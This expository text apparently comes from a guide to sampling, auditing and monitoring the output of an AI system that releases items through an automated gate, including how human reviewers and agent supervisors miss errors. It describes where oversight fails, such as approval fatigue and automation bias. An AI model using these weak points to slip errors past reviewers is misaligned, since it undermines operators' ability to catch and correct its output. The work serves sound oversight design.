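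Suppose 1 of the 60 first-pass items and 6 of the 40 repaired items are wrong. The sample's 7% error rate is higher than the estimated rate for all releases because repaired items, which were wrong more often, make up 40% of the sample but only 9% of the releases. Each first-pass item in the sample represents 8,750 / 60, or about 146, released items, while each repaired item represents 850 / 40, or about 21. The estimate is therefore 146 wrong first-pass items and 128 wrong repaired ones. Together they are 2.8% of the releases, and nearly half of them come from the repair step.

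In general, the operator can estimate the error rate by counting each wrong item found as 1/π items, where π is the probability with which the system selected it for reading, and dividing the total by the number of items released. This lets the operator sample some items, such as replies about expensive orders, at a higher rate than others. But every released item must have some chance of selection, and the operator must know that chance. A wrong reply found through a customer's complaint has no known π. The operator should correct it and look for its cause, but leave it out of the estimate.

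Uneven sampling makes the overall figure somewhat less precise. With only 60 readings for the large group, one more wrong item among them would raise the estimate by 146 wrong items, or 1.5 percentage points. The overall rate is most precise when each group's share of the readings is proportional to its size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's error rate. If the rates are 2.3% and 15%, about 19 of the 100 readings should go to repaired items. An operator deciding whether to keep the repair step may still prefer 40.

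### Accepting or rejecting whole lots

An estimate describes past releases, but manufacturers have long used samples to decide whether to ship goods at all, a practice called *acceptance sampling*. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of it at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s on. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

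A *lot* is a group of items that the producer accepts or rejects together. The inspector draws a random sample of n items and accepts the lot if no more than c of them are wrong, where c is the *acceptance number*. The *operating characteristic* is the curve that shows the probability of accepting a lot for each possible share of wrong items in it.

With n = 60 and c = 0, one wrong item in the sample is enough to reject the lot. If a share r of a large lot is wrong, the lot passes with probability (1 − r)⁶⁰. A lot with 1% wrong passes 55% of the time, and one with 5% wrong passes 4.6% of the time. The plan stops most bad lots, but it also rejects nearly half of the lots with 1% wrong, an error rate many operators would be glad to have.

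Dodge and Romig also calculated what customers receive in the long run. Under their rules, the producer inspects every item in a rejected lot and replaces the wrong ones, so rejected lots go out with no errors. Accepted lots go out with the errors in their unread part. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, gives the resulting *average outgoing quality* for lots of N items:

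average outgoing quality = r · P(r) · (N − n) / N

P(r) is the probability that a lot passes. Despite its name, this quantity measures errors, so lower is better. For large lots the last factor is close to 1, and the plan with 60 readings gives these figures:

| Wrong items in the lots | Lots that pass | Average outgoing quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.55% |
| 1.6% | 37% | 0.61% |
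| 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
| 3% | 16% | 0.48% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 0.23% |

The last column rises and then falls, because very bad lots nearly always fail and the producer then cleans them completely. Its maximum, the *average outgoing quality limit*, is about 0.6%, at r = 1/61. So with only 60 items read per lot, customers receive no more than about 0.6% wrong items on average, however bad production gets.

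A lone operator doesn't have time to read every item in each lot that fails a sample check. Suppose they divide the month's 9,600 items into five lots of 1,920 and read a sample of 60 from each. The samples alone use up the 300 readings available for the month. If 2.3% of the items are wrong, about three quarters of the lots will fail because their samples contain at least one error, and the operator will have to read the other 1,860 items in each failed lot. The total averages about 7,300 readings a month.

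Items that arrive in a continuous stream don't fall naturally into lots. Dodge designed a plan for such production in 1943. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes it as the first of its kind. The inspector reads every item until a set number in a row are correct, then reads only a random share. On finding a wrong item, the inspector goes back to reading every item. This plan also has an outgoing quality limit.

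Suppose the operator reads every item until 50 in a row are correct, then reads one in 50. With no errors, that takes about 190 readings a month. If 2.3% of items are wrong, the operator keeps returning to full reading and needs about 590 readings a month, yet the release error rate falls only to 2.2%. The release error rate reaches its guaranteed limit of 4.1% when about 6% of items are wrong, and the operator is then reading about 3,000 a month. Both of Dodge's guarantees depend on the inspector reading more when production gets worse, which an operator with a fixed 30 hours cannot do.

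### Why withholding a failed lot may improve nothing

An operator who can't read a failed lot might withhold it. If every item has the same independent chance of being wrong, this doesn't improve the quality of the unchecked items that go out, because those in failed lots are no more likely to be wrong than those in lots that pass.

In that case, drawing a sample splits the lot into two groups of independent items, and the number of wrong items in one group carries no information about the other. Alexander Mood proved this in 1943. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, works through the proof and gives the expected number of wrong items in a lot of N items when the sample contains k:

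expected wrong items in the lot = k + (N − n)r

The second term doesn't depend on k. With lots of 1,920 items and r = 2.3%, the unread part of a lot contains about 43 wrong items on average, whether the operator found none in the sample or three. Withholding the failed lots removes three quarters of the output but lowers the release error rate only from 2.3% to 2.2%. That reduction comes entirely from the 60 items in each passing lot that the operator has read and found correct.

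*Statistical Quality Control* has a similar example. A factory makes pieces, 4% of which are defective, packs them in lots of 50 and accepts a lot if a sample of five contains no defective pieces. It rejects 18.5% of its lots, but 3.6% of the pieces in the accepted lots are still defective.

Barnett was replying to two quality specialists, Allison and Ude, who went too far in concluding from Mood's proof that a sample contains no information about its lot. The sample is part of the lot, so a bad sample means the whole lot is slightly worse. A sample also helps the operator estimate r if it is unknown, which is why audit samples work. But if r is the same for every lot, a bad sample gives the operator as much reason to distrust the lots that passed as the one that failed.

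### When lots differ

Sampling can improve the quality of released items if some lots are worse than others. Hald describes it as protection against outliers, meaning lots made when something was wrong with the process. Without outliers, a producer whose normal quality is acceptable should ship everything without inspection.

Model output probably has many outliers, because one wrong entry in a table or one bad prompt can spoil every item that uses it. Even without such a fault, error rates can differ a lot between subjects. In Columbia's audit, 25.6 of every 10,000 physics papers contained a fabricated reference, compared with 4.3 of every 10,000 chemistry papers.

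Suppose nine lots in ten have 1% wrong items and the tenth has 20%, perhaps because the returns policy changed for one product line. If the operator releases every lot, 2.9% of released items are wrong. If the operator instead checks 60 items from each lot and withholds the lot if any are wrong (n = 60, c = 0), almost no bad lots pass and the error rate falls to 1%. But this plan also withholds 45% of the good lots. If the operator allows up to two wrong items in the sample, almost all the bad lots still fail, and 98% of the good ones pass.

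Detecting such a large difference doesn't take 60 readings. A plan with n = 20 and c = 1 passes 98% of the good lots and 7% of the bad ones, for a release error rate of 1.1%. The operator's 100 monthly audit readings would cover five lots.

Telling a batch with 1% errors from one with 3% takes far more work. Klie and colleagues calculated sampling plans that reject at most 1% of batches with a 1% error rate and accept at most 10% of batches with a 3% error rate. They tested the plans in simulation on two well-known datasets whose error rates other researchers had already measured.

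| Method | CoNLL 2003 (6.4% wrong) | IMDB (2.0% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sample | 585 readings | 682 readings |
| One item at a time, with an upper limit | 92 on average | 462 on average |
| Estimating the error rate to within 1 point | 803 to 1,389 | 992 to 1,993 |

In the second method, called *sequential sampling*, the inspector stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. This saves the most reading when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. CoNLL's error rate was far above the 3% threshold, so 92 readings were enough on average. IMDB's error rate was between the two thresholds, and its batches took five times as many readings. A lone operator can use the same method to reject a very bad batch after a handful of readings, but deciding a single close case would take more than a month of reading.

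How the operator groups items into lots matters as much as the sampling plan. Items that could share a fault, such as replies about one product line or articles that draw on the same source, belong in the same lot. If the operator shuffles all the items before dividing them, every lot has about the same error rate and Mood's result applies again. The operator also has to hold the lots while reading the samples, which is easy for encyclopedia articles but often impossible for customer replies.

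### Noticing a change over time

Even if the operator releases everything immediately, regular audit samples can show that the error rate has risen. Barnett suggests using a control chart. The operator plots the number of wrong items in each sample and investigates when it exceeds a fixed limit, usually the normal average plus three standard deviations.

Suppose 2% of released items are normally wrong and the operator reads 100 every four weeks. The limit is 2 + 3 × √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 6.2, so seven or more wrong items in a sample are a signal. At a steady 2%, the chart gives a false signal about once in 19 years. If the rate rises to 6%, each sample has a 39% chance of giving a signal, so the operator needs two or three samples on average, or about ten weeks, to get one.

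The chart treats each sample separately, so several moderately bad samples in a row don't trigger a signal. A cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, adds up the results from successive samples. Suppose the operator reads 25 items a week instead of 100 every four weeks. Each week, they add the number of wrong items to a running total and subtract 1, never letting the total fall below zero. They investigate when it reaches 4.

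For example, if six weekly samples contain 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 and 3 wrong items, the total goes 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, and the chart signals in the sixth week. No single week looks alarming, and the first four contain five wrong items, too few for the other chart to signal. At a steady 2% error rate, this CUSUM gives a false signal about once in 14 years. After a rise to 6%, it takes just under eight weeks on average to signal, and after a jump to 20%, one or two.

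Saving two weeks with the same number of readings is useful, but the method is still slow. The system releases 2,400 items a week, so if the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, an average of about 740 additional wrong items go out before the check signals the change. A lone operator can limit the damage by reading more items for a week or two after every known change, such as a new model version, a new prompt or an edit to the policy table. The gate's own statistics would not show that it had begun to miss more errors.

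The operator also has to draw samples the same way each time. If they start reading more repaired items and fewer first-pass ones, they will find more wrong items even though nothing has changed for users.

### Checking part of a long item

All the calculations so far treat reading an item as one step. That is reasonable for a customer reply, but an encyclopedia article may contain 80 factual claims, and the operator may have time to check only five. Since the system releases the article as a whole, one false claim makes it a wrong item.

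Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much such a check can show. Let an article have n claims, of which d are false, and let the operator check b claims at random. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims from n, all equally likely. The operator misses every false claim only if all b come from the n − d true ones, which can happen in C(n − d, b) ways. The chance that a bad article passes is therefore

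C(n − d, b) / C(n, b)

The second column of the next table gives the formula's results for five checks and two false claims. The third column gives the chance that an article that passed has no false claims, if half of all articles had none before the check.

| Claims in the article | Chance that a bad article passes | Chance that a passing article is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 55% | 64% |
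| 40 | 76% | 57% |
| 80 | 88% | 53% |

For an article of 80 claims, the check raises the operator's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Adding true sentences could therefore make a bad article more likely to pass. To reach 80% confidence, the operator must check 5 claims in a 10-claim article but 40 in an 80-claim article. For 90%, the numbers are 7 and 53.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial articles that they assembled from claims with known labels. The results were bound to match the formula closely, and did, because the simulated checker used those labels to identify exactly which claims were false. The experiment shows that the arithmetic is right but not how false claims are distributed in model-written text.

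The table assumes two false claims however long the article is, and that assumption makes a big difference. If 20% of the claims are false at every length, five checks miss 22% of bad articles with 10 claims and 32% of those with 80, a much smaller increase than in the table. A partial check therefore works worst on articles that are almost entirely right, the kind a good model and a good gate produce.

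Checking only part of each sampled article can also make the release error rate look too low. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled articles each contain 80 claims, two of them false, and the operator checks five random claims per article. On average, they will find a false claim in only two or three of the articles. If they record the rest as correct, they will report an error rate of about 2.4%, when the true rate is 20%.

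The operator can instead report the error rate per claim. The same 500 checks would include two or three false claims on average, matching the true rate of 0.5%. But this rate does not determine how many articles contain a false claim. If each claim had an independent 0.5% chance of being false, about 33% of the articles would contain at least one, but in this example 20% do. Real errors may be even more concentrated. In Columbia's audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. To learn how many articles contain false claims, the operator has to read some articles in full, even if that means covering far fewer of them.

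## How reliable the operator's own reading is

Readers miss errors, which makes the release error rate look lower than it is. The estimates so far ignore these misses because they treat the operator's verdict as correct. Let h be the share of wrong items that the operator recognises as wrong when reading them.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) closely resembles checking customer replies. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and recorded what the doctors changed before "sending" it, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Four of the drafts contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately, Epocrates reports, which puts h between 25% and 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited,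 and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

This simulation was small, but its readers were doctors checking short texts in their own field. Many operators will know less about the items they check.

### Fluent text and missing text

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Fluency may also make people defer more to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

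Omissions are especially hard to notice, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, makes this point about simulated consultations. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers removed nearly nine tenths of them. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which may explain why these reviewers did so much better than Biro's doctors. h varies too much between tasks for an operator to use a figure from someone else's task.

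### Deference to an automated verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions actually came from the experimenters, so the size of the effect may differ with a real AI product.

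Explaining the verdict doesn't reliably help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-check cause problems. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

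Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged. People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%, and this was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Everyone who received help had also read warnings that it might be misleading, so a warning on the operator's screen is unlikely to be enough.

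When the researchers repeated the test with more practised people, showing them quotations as evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

Experts also miss many errors when asked to check a machine's judgement directly. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts reviewed its ratings, some of which contained planted errors, and disagreed with only 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had recognised a problem.

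### Errors that hardly ever occur

If 2.3% of released items are wrong, an audit sample of 100 contains about two of them. The operator therefore reads dozens of correct items in a row, which makes the next wrong one easier to miss. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

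Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

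The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most such misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

An operator may also miss an error because that kind of error is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a luggage-screening game found 92% of the forbidden objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who has learned to spot wrong return periods may therefore overlook the one reply that includes another customer's address. These experiments used pictures,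 and the effect may be larger or smaller for text, but an audit sample also has few errors and long runs of good items.

### How developers supervise software agents

Operators miss some errors because they have stopped reading closely. When an AI agent repeatedly asks permission for its next step, users may begin to approve without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call this *approval fatigue*. An operator deciding on one quarantined item after another faces the same temptation.

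For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most of the developers were very experienced programmers, and 12 used software agents every day. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers into themes.

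The developers put considerable effort into instructions and planning but rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and it was hard because they hadn't written the code themselves. Every correction by the agent could also change something else, so they felt they had to review everything again. Some did so. One developer working on a larger system read and approved every line. Others relied on four shortcuts:

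- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or a diagram that the agent had drawn.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another ran two agents on the same task and felt safer when they agreed, although models often share errors.

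Agents produce more than anyone can examine, so people settle for supervision that is good enough. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts this involves as "necessary adaptations" rather than lazy, and they think the useful debate is about which ones are worth keeping.

Mitchell and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from some of the same evidence, although Samir Passi is an author of both papers. They accept that shortcuts are practical and important, but argue that heavy use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires, so a supervisor who seems adequate today will be less adequate next year. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate supervisors and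 preserve their skills.

Neither paper measures how many errors the shortcuts let through. The interviews cover a small group of people, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, with fairly small tasks. The position paper relies on studies of other kinds of automation for much of its case about long-term decline. Dhanorkar and colleagues seem right that some shortcuts are unavoidable when a model produces 10,000 items a month. But the second shortcut, looking only at the test results, is useless for the audit sample. Every item in the sample has already passed the gate, so the test results won't show any errors that remain. Rotation isn't available to someone who works alone.

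### Correcting the estimates

Suppose the operator reads 300 released items and finds 3 wrong ones, an observed rate of 1%. If h is 70%, those 3 are only 70% of the wrong items expected in the sample, so

release error rate ≈ (wrong items found / items read) / h = 1% / 0.7 ≈ 1.4%

The upper limit changes in the same way when the operator finds no errors in a sample. If r is the release error rate and h is the chance that the operator notices an error, the chance that a randomly chosen item is wrong and the operator notices is r·h. After n items with no errors found, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for r·h, and therefore about 3/(nh) for r.

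The next table applies both corrections, using values of h similar to those in the experiments. The first three results are for 3 wrong items found in 300.

| h | Similar to | Release error rate | 95% confidence interval | Wrong items among 9,600 released | Upper limit after 100 items with no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reader | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 96 | 3.0% |
| 70% | Radiologists in the clinic (Evans and colleagues) | 1.4% | 0.3% to 4.1% | 137 | 4.3% |
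| 44% | Experts checking AI ratings (*EduPanel*) | 2.3% | 0.5% to 6.6% | 218 | 6.8% |
| 30% | Doctors checking AI drafts (PCMed Project) | 3.3% | 0.7% to 9.6% | 320 | 10.0% |

Wrong items that the operator fails to recognise among those that passed also make the gate look better than it is. In the earlier example, the operator estimated that the gate had stopped 800 wrong items and passed 175, a detection rate of 82%. If the operator recognised every wrong item among those stopped but only 70% of those that passed, the corrected estimate is 250 passed and the detection rate falls to 76%.

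The correction assumes that the operator never calls a correct item wrong. At the 10% false-alarm rate of the *EduPanel* experts, someone reading 300 correct items would report 30 errors, and dividing by h would raise that number further. The operator should therefore confirm each suspected error against the policy table or another source before counting it, which takes little time because there are few of them.

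### Planting known errors

To measure h, the operator needs items with known faults. A program can copy correct items, insert a fault into each copy, mix the copies unmarked into the reading pile and record how many the operator catches. The planted copies must stay outside the publishing system, and the operator leaves them out of the estimated release error rate.

Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine audits. None of their radiologists reported recognising a planted case, though preparing the cases with invented names and records was laborious. Airports already do something similar, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Threat Image Projection systems add a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tell the screener at once if they catch it. Screeners whose monthly score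 falls too low have to retrain.

The number of planted errors limits how precisely the operator can estimate h. If they catch 14 out of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. An observed error rate of 1% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 1.1% to 2.2%, before accounting for uncertainty from the audit sample. Planting ten errors a month takes an hour of reading, and pooling the results across months narrows the interval.

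The planted faults also have to be realistic. The *EduPanel* experts caught large errors almost twice as often as small ones, so obvious planted faults would make h look too high. It is best to base planted faults on errors that passed the gate and were discovered later, for example through complaints.

Planting errors may also improve the operator's reading. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the Ts when the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two target letters, students improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. An operator who plants only wrong return periods may therefore get better at finding those and little else, which is a reason to vary the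 planted faults. A further experiment suggested that planting works mainly by making errors seem more common, and less through feedback.

Other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven, including making people answer more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

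### Hiding the gate's verdict

The experiments on automation bias suggest that the operator should judge an item before seeing what the gate found. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to commit to a decision first.

An operator who reads quarantined items on Monday and the audit sample on Tuesday knows the gate's verdict on every item, even if the screen hides it. A program can prevent this by shuffling the 200 quarantined items with the 100 released ones in the audit sample and showing the gate's findings only after each judgement. If three quarters of the quarantined items are wrong, about half of the mixed pile is wrong, compared with about 2% of the audit sample alone. That may also counter the low-prevalence effect, though Becker's second experiment is a reason for caution. The quarantined items contain faults that the gate can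 detect, while the operator needs to find those it can't. Reading without the gate's findings is also slower, so the operator may want to do this for only part of the quarantine.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people assessed 60 responses from an AI application without seeing the automated gate's verdicts. The gate had passed 40 of the responses. One person agreed with it on 66.7% of the cases and the other on 63.3%. The second person's agreement was no better than chance, given how often that person and the gate each passed a response. The gate mostly checked structure while the people judged content, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong, but it did show the developers that a pass was weaker evidence of quality than it had seemed.

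*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reported a better result. A panel of language models had decided whether AI-written reviews of a scientific paper detected errors planted in it. One of the researchers judged the same 132 cases without seeing the panel's decisions and agreed with 127 of them. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which suggests that the panel credited slightly too many. The check covered one paper and one reader. Neither study included people who could see the verdict, so the case for hiding it still depends on the experiments by Dratsch and Jain.

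### Rereading items and limiting sessions

The operator can also put some items back in the pile a few weeks later, without the earlier verdict, and compare the two readings. This helps if misses are lapses of attention. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people searching for a clearly visible T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of the targets, and that missing a target tends not to change the chance of missing it again. If each reading catches 70% of the wrong items (h = 70%) and misses are independent, two readings would catch 91%.

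*Errors in visual search* reports that people miss more of the harder targets consistently. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, displays with one easy and one hard target led to a miss on both viewings 17.8% of the time. The rate for displays with two easy targets was 4.8%, about what chance would produce.

Rereading therefore overestimates h. Suppose 20 items are wrong, and the operator lacks the knowledge to recognise 8 of them but has an 80% chance of catching each of the other 12. The true h is 48%. But the first reading will have caught about 80% of the errors found in the second, so comparing the two readings gives an estimate of 80%. Planted errors avoid this problem if they include faults that the operator finds difficult to recognise.

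Of the four remedies, limiting session length has the weakest support. The findings on mind wandering and Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation to train people to notice fatigue both lend it some support, but none of these experiments compared short sessions with long ones. The radiologists who read for three hours missed few cancers, but half of their cases had one. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted errors could show when an operator's attention starts to fail, but this would be slow. Telling an h of 80% early in a session from 60% late in it would take about 80 planted errors in each part, or 16 months at ten a month. The operator can spread the 300 readings over 20 working days without waiting for that evidence, because reading 15 items a day, which takes an hour and a half, adds nothing to the total reading time.

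## Which errors remain: the whole design calculated

Most items go out unread however carefully the operator reads, so the errors users receive depend mainly on the gate and the repair step together. In the running example, the gate's first run releases 200 wrong items and stops 1,250 items, 800 of them wrong and 450 correct. Suppose the repair attempt corrects half of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the correct ones, and the gate's second run then stops 60% of the wrong items and 20% of the correct ones. These four rates are invented, like the rest of the example.

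| Stage | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Released at the first run | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 | 2.3% |
| Stopped at the first run | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% |
| The same items after repair | 445 | 805 | 1,250 | 36% |
| Released at the second run | 178 | 644 | 822 | 21.7% |
| Held in quarantine | 267 | 161 | 428 | 62% |
| All releases | 378 | 9,194 | 9,572 | 3.9% |

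The repair step adds 644 correct items to the month's output and nearly doubles the number of wrong ones. Of the 178 wrong items it releases, 160 were already wrong before the repair attempt and 18 were correct until the attempt introduced an error. A repaired reply is more than nine times as likely to be wrong as one that passed the first time, and the customer cannot tell from the reply whether it was repaired.

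### The formulas

As before, a is the share of wrong stopped items that the repair attempt corrects and b the share of correct ones that it breaks. Let s₂ and f₂ be the detection rate and false alarm rate of the second run. As shares of everything generated, the wrong and correct items after repair are

W = (1 − a)·p·s + b·(1 − p)·f

C = a·p·s + (1 − b)·(1 − p)·f

The second run releases (1 − s₂)W wrong items and (1 − f₂)C correct ones, and holds s₂W + f₂C. For the whole design,

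release error rate = [p(1 − s) + (1 − s₂)W] / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f) + (1 − s₂)W + (1 − f₂)C]

The same gate runs twice, but the second run checks a different population of items, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse. If s₂ = s and f₂ = f, the repair step would release 89 wrong items instead of 178.

Every wrong item that enters repair has just failed the gate, so if the model returns it with the same fault, a gate made of ordinary code will stop it again. The danger is in items whose fault has changed. Suppose 200 of the 445 wrong items still have their old fault and the gate stops all of them. To stop 60% of all 445, it then has to stop only 67 of the other 245, or 27%. Those 245 have faults the gate has not yet detected, and the model wrote them after reading why the gate rejected the earlier versions.

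False alarms repeat for a similar reason. Of the 805 items that are correct after repair, the repair fixed 400, and the other 405 were correct all along but set off the gate the first time. If the gate stops 5% of the repaired 400, it has to stop about 35% of the other 405 to reach f₂ = 20%.

### When to stop repairing

Let V be the value of releasing a correct item and L the loss from releasing a wrong one, and suppose for now that a held item is worth nothing. If a share q of a group is wrong, releasing the group gains (1 − q)V per item and loses qL. Releasing it unread is worthwhile only if

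q < V / (V + L)

which is the same as L/V < (1 − q)/q. For the 822 repaired items, q is 21.7% and the limit on L/V is about 3.6.

Suppose the system makes a second repair attempt on the 428 held items. Most of the easy faults have gone, so it corrects only a quarter of the wrong items, and the other rates stay the same. The gate then releases another 256 items, of which 87, or 33.8%, are wrong. This second round is worthwhile only if L/V is below about 2.0.

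The next table gives the net value of each group, in units of V.

| L/V | 8,750 first-pass items | 822 after one repair | 256 after a second repair | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8,350 | +466 | +83 | At least two attempts |
| 3 | +7,950 | +110 | −90 | One attempt |
| 5 | +7,550 | −246 | −263 | No repaired item goes out unread |
| 50 | −1,450 | −8,256 | −4,158 | Nothing goes out unread |

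One repair attempt is therefore best when the loss from a wrong item (L) is between about 2.0 and 3.6 times the value of a correct one (V). This range is narrow, and an operator can seldom estimate L/V that closely. When L/V is above about 3.6, the design should send every repaired item to the operator or withhold it. When L/V is above about 43, even items that passed the gate on the first try do more harm than good on average.

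The operator has to apply the rule to each round separately. At L/V = 5, the first-pass and repaired items together still have a large positive value, so an operator who looks only at the total would miss that the repair step reduces it.

The 50% success rate is also generous. At the 34% Arimbur measured for a first repair on short programs, 29.7% of the repaired releases would be wrong and the limit would fall to 2.4. At the 14.3% from *CausalVerify*, 41% would be wrong and the limit would be 1.4. For hard work, automatic release after repair makes sense only when the harm from a wrong item is little more than the benefit from a correct one.

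Repair can still be useful above the limit if it is done before the operator reads the items. Of 300 stopped items taken straight from the first run, about 108 would be correct, compared with about 235 of 300 that have passed the gate after repair. The operator can then release more than twice as many good items in the same reading time.

A held item may have some value, because the operator might read and release it. If that chance is worth m per item, the condition becomes q < (V − m)/(V + L). With L = 3V and m = 0.2V, the limit on q falls from 25% to 20%, and the 822 repaired items should no longer go out unread.

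The other refinement is to apply the rule to each kind of fault separately. Suppose 300 of the 822 had only format faults and 9 of these 300 are wrong, while 169 of the remaining 522 are wrong. At L = 3V, releasing the format group is worth +264V and releasing the rest is worth −154V. Releasing only the format group is therefore worth more than twice as much as releasing everything, although applying the rule to the average error rate of 21.7% would have led to releasing both groups.

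### Where the 300 readings go

The operator's 300 readings find very different numbers of errors depending on which items they cover.

| Items read | Share wrong | Result of 300 readings |
|---|---|---|
| All released items, at random | 3.9% | 12 wrong items found |
| First-pass items | 2.3% | 7 wrong items found |
| Repaired items | 21.7% | 65 wrong items found |
| Held items | 62% | 113 correct items found |

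Finding an error prevents its release only if the operator reads the item before it goes out. Repaired items have already taken longer than the rest, so they can often be held for another day. But an operator who spent the whole month reading them and caught every error would lower the release error rate only from 3.9% to 3.3%. Withholding all repaired items would lower it to 2.3% without any reading, but 644 correct items would be withheld too.

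The operator still needs to read some first-pass items, because they contain 200 of the 378 wrong items and are where a new kind of false pass appears first. If the first-pass error rate rose from 2.3% to 6%, users would receive about 325 more wrong items, nearly twice as many as the repair step releases, and an operator who read only repaired items might see no change. By the rule of three, 100 random readings will very probably include an example of any fault that affects 3% of first-pass items. Moving those 100 readings away from repaired items means finding about 19 fewer errors, which seems acceptable.

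The other 200 can go to repaired items or to held ones. A perfect reader would stop 43 wrong items by reading repaired ones, or rescue 75 correct items by reading held ones. Reading repaired items is therefore better if L is more than about 1.7 times V.

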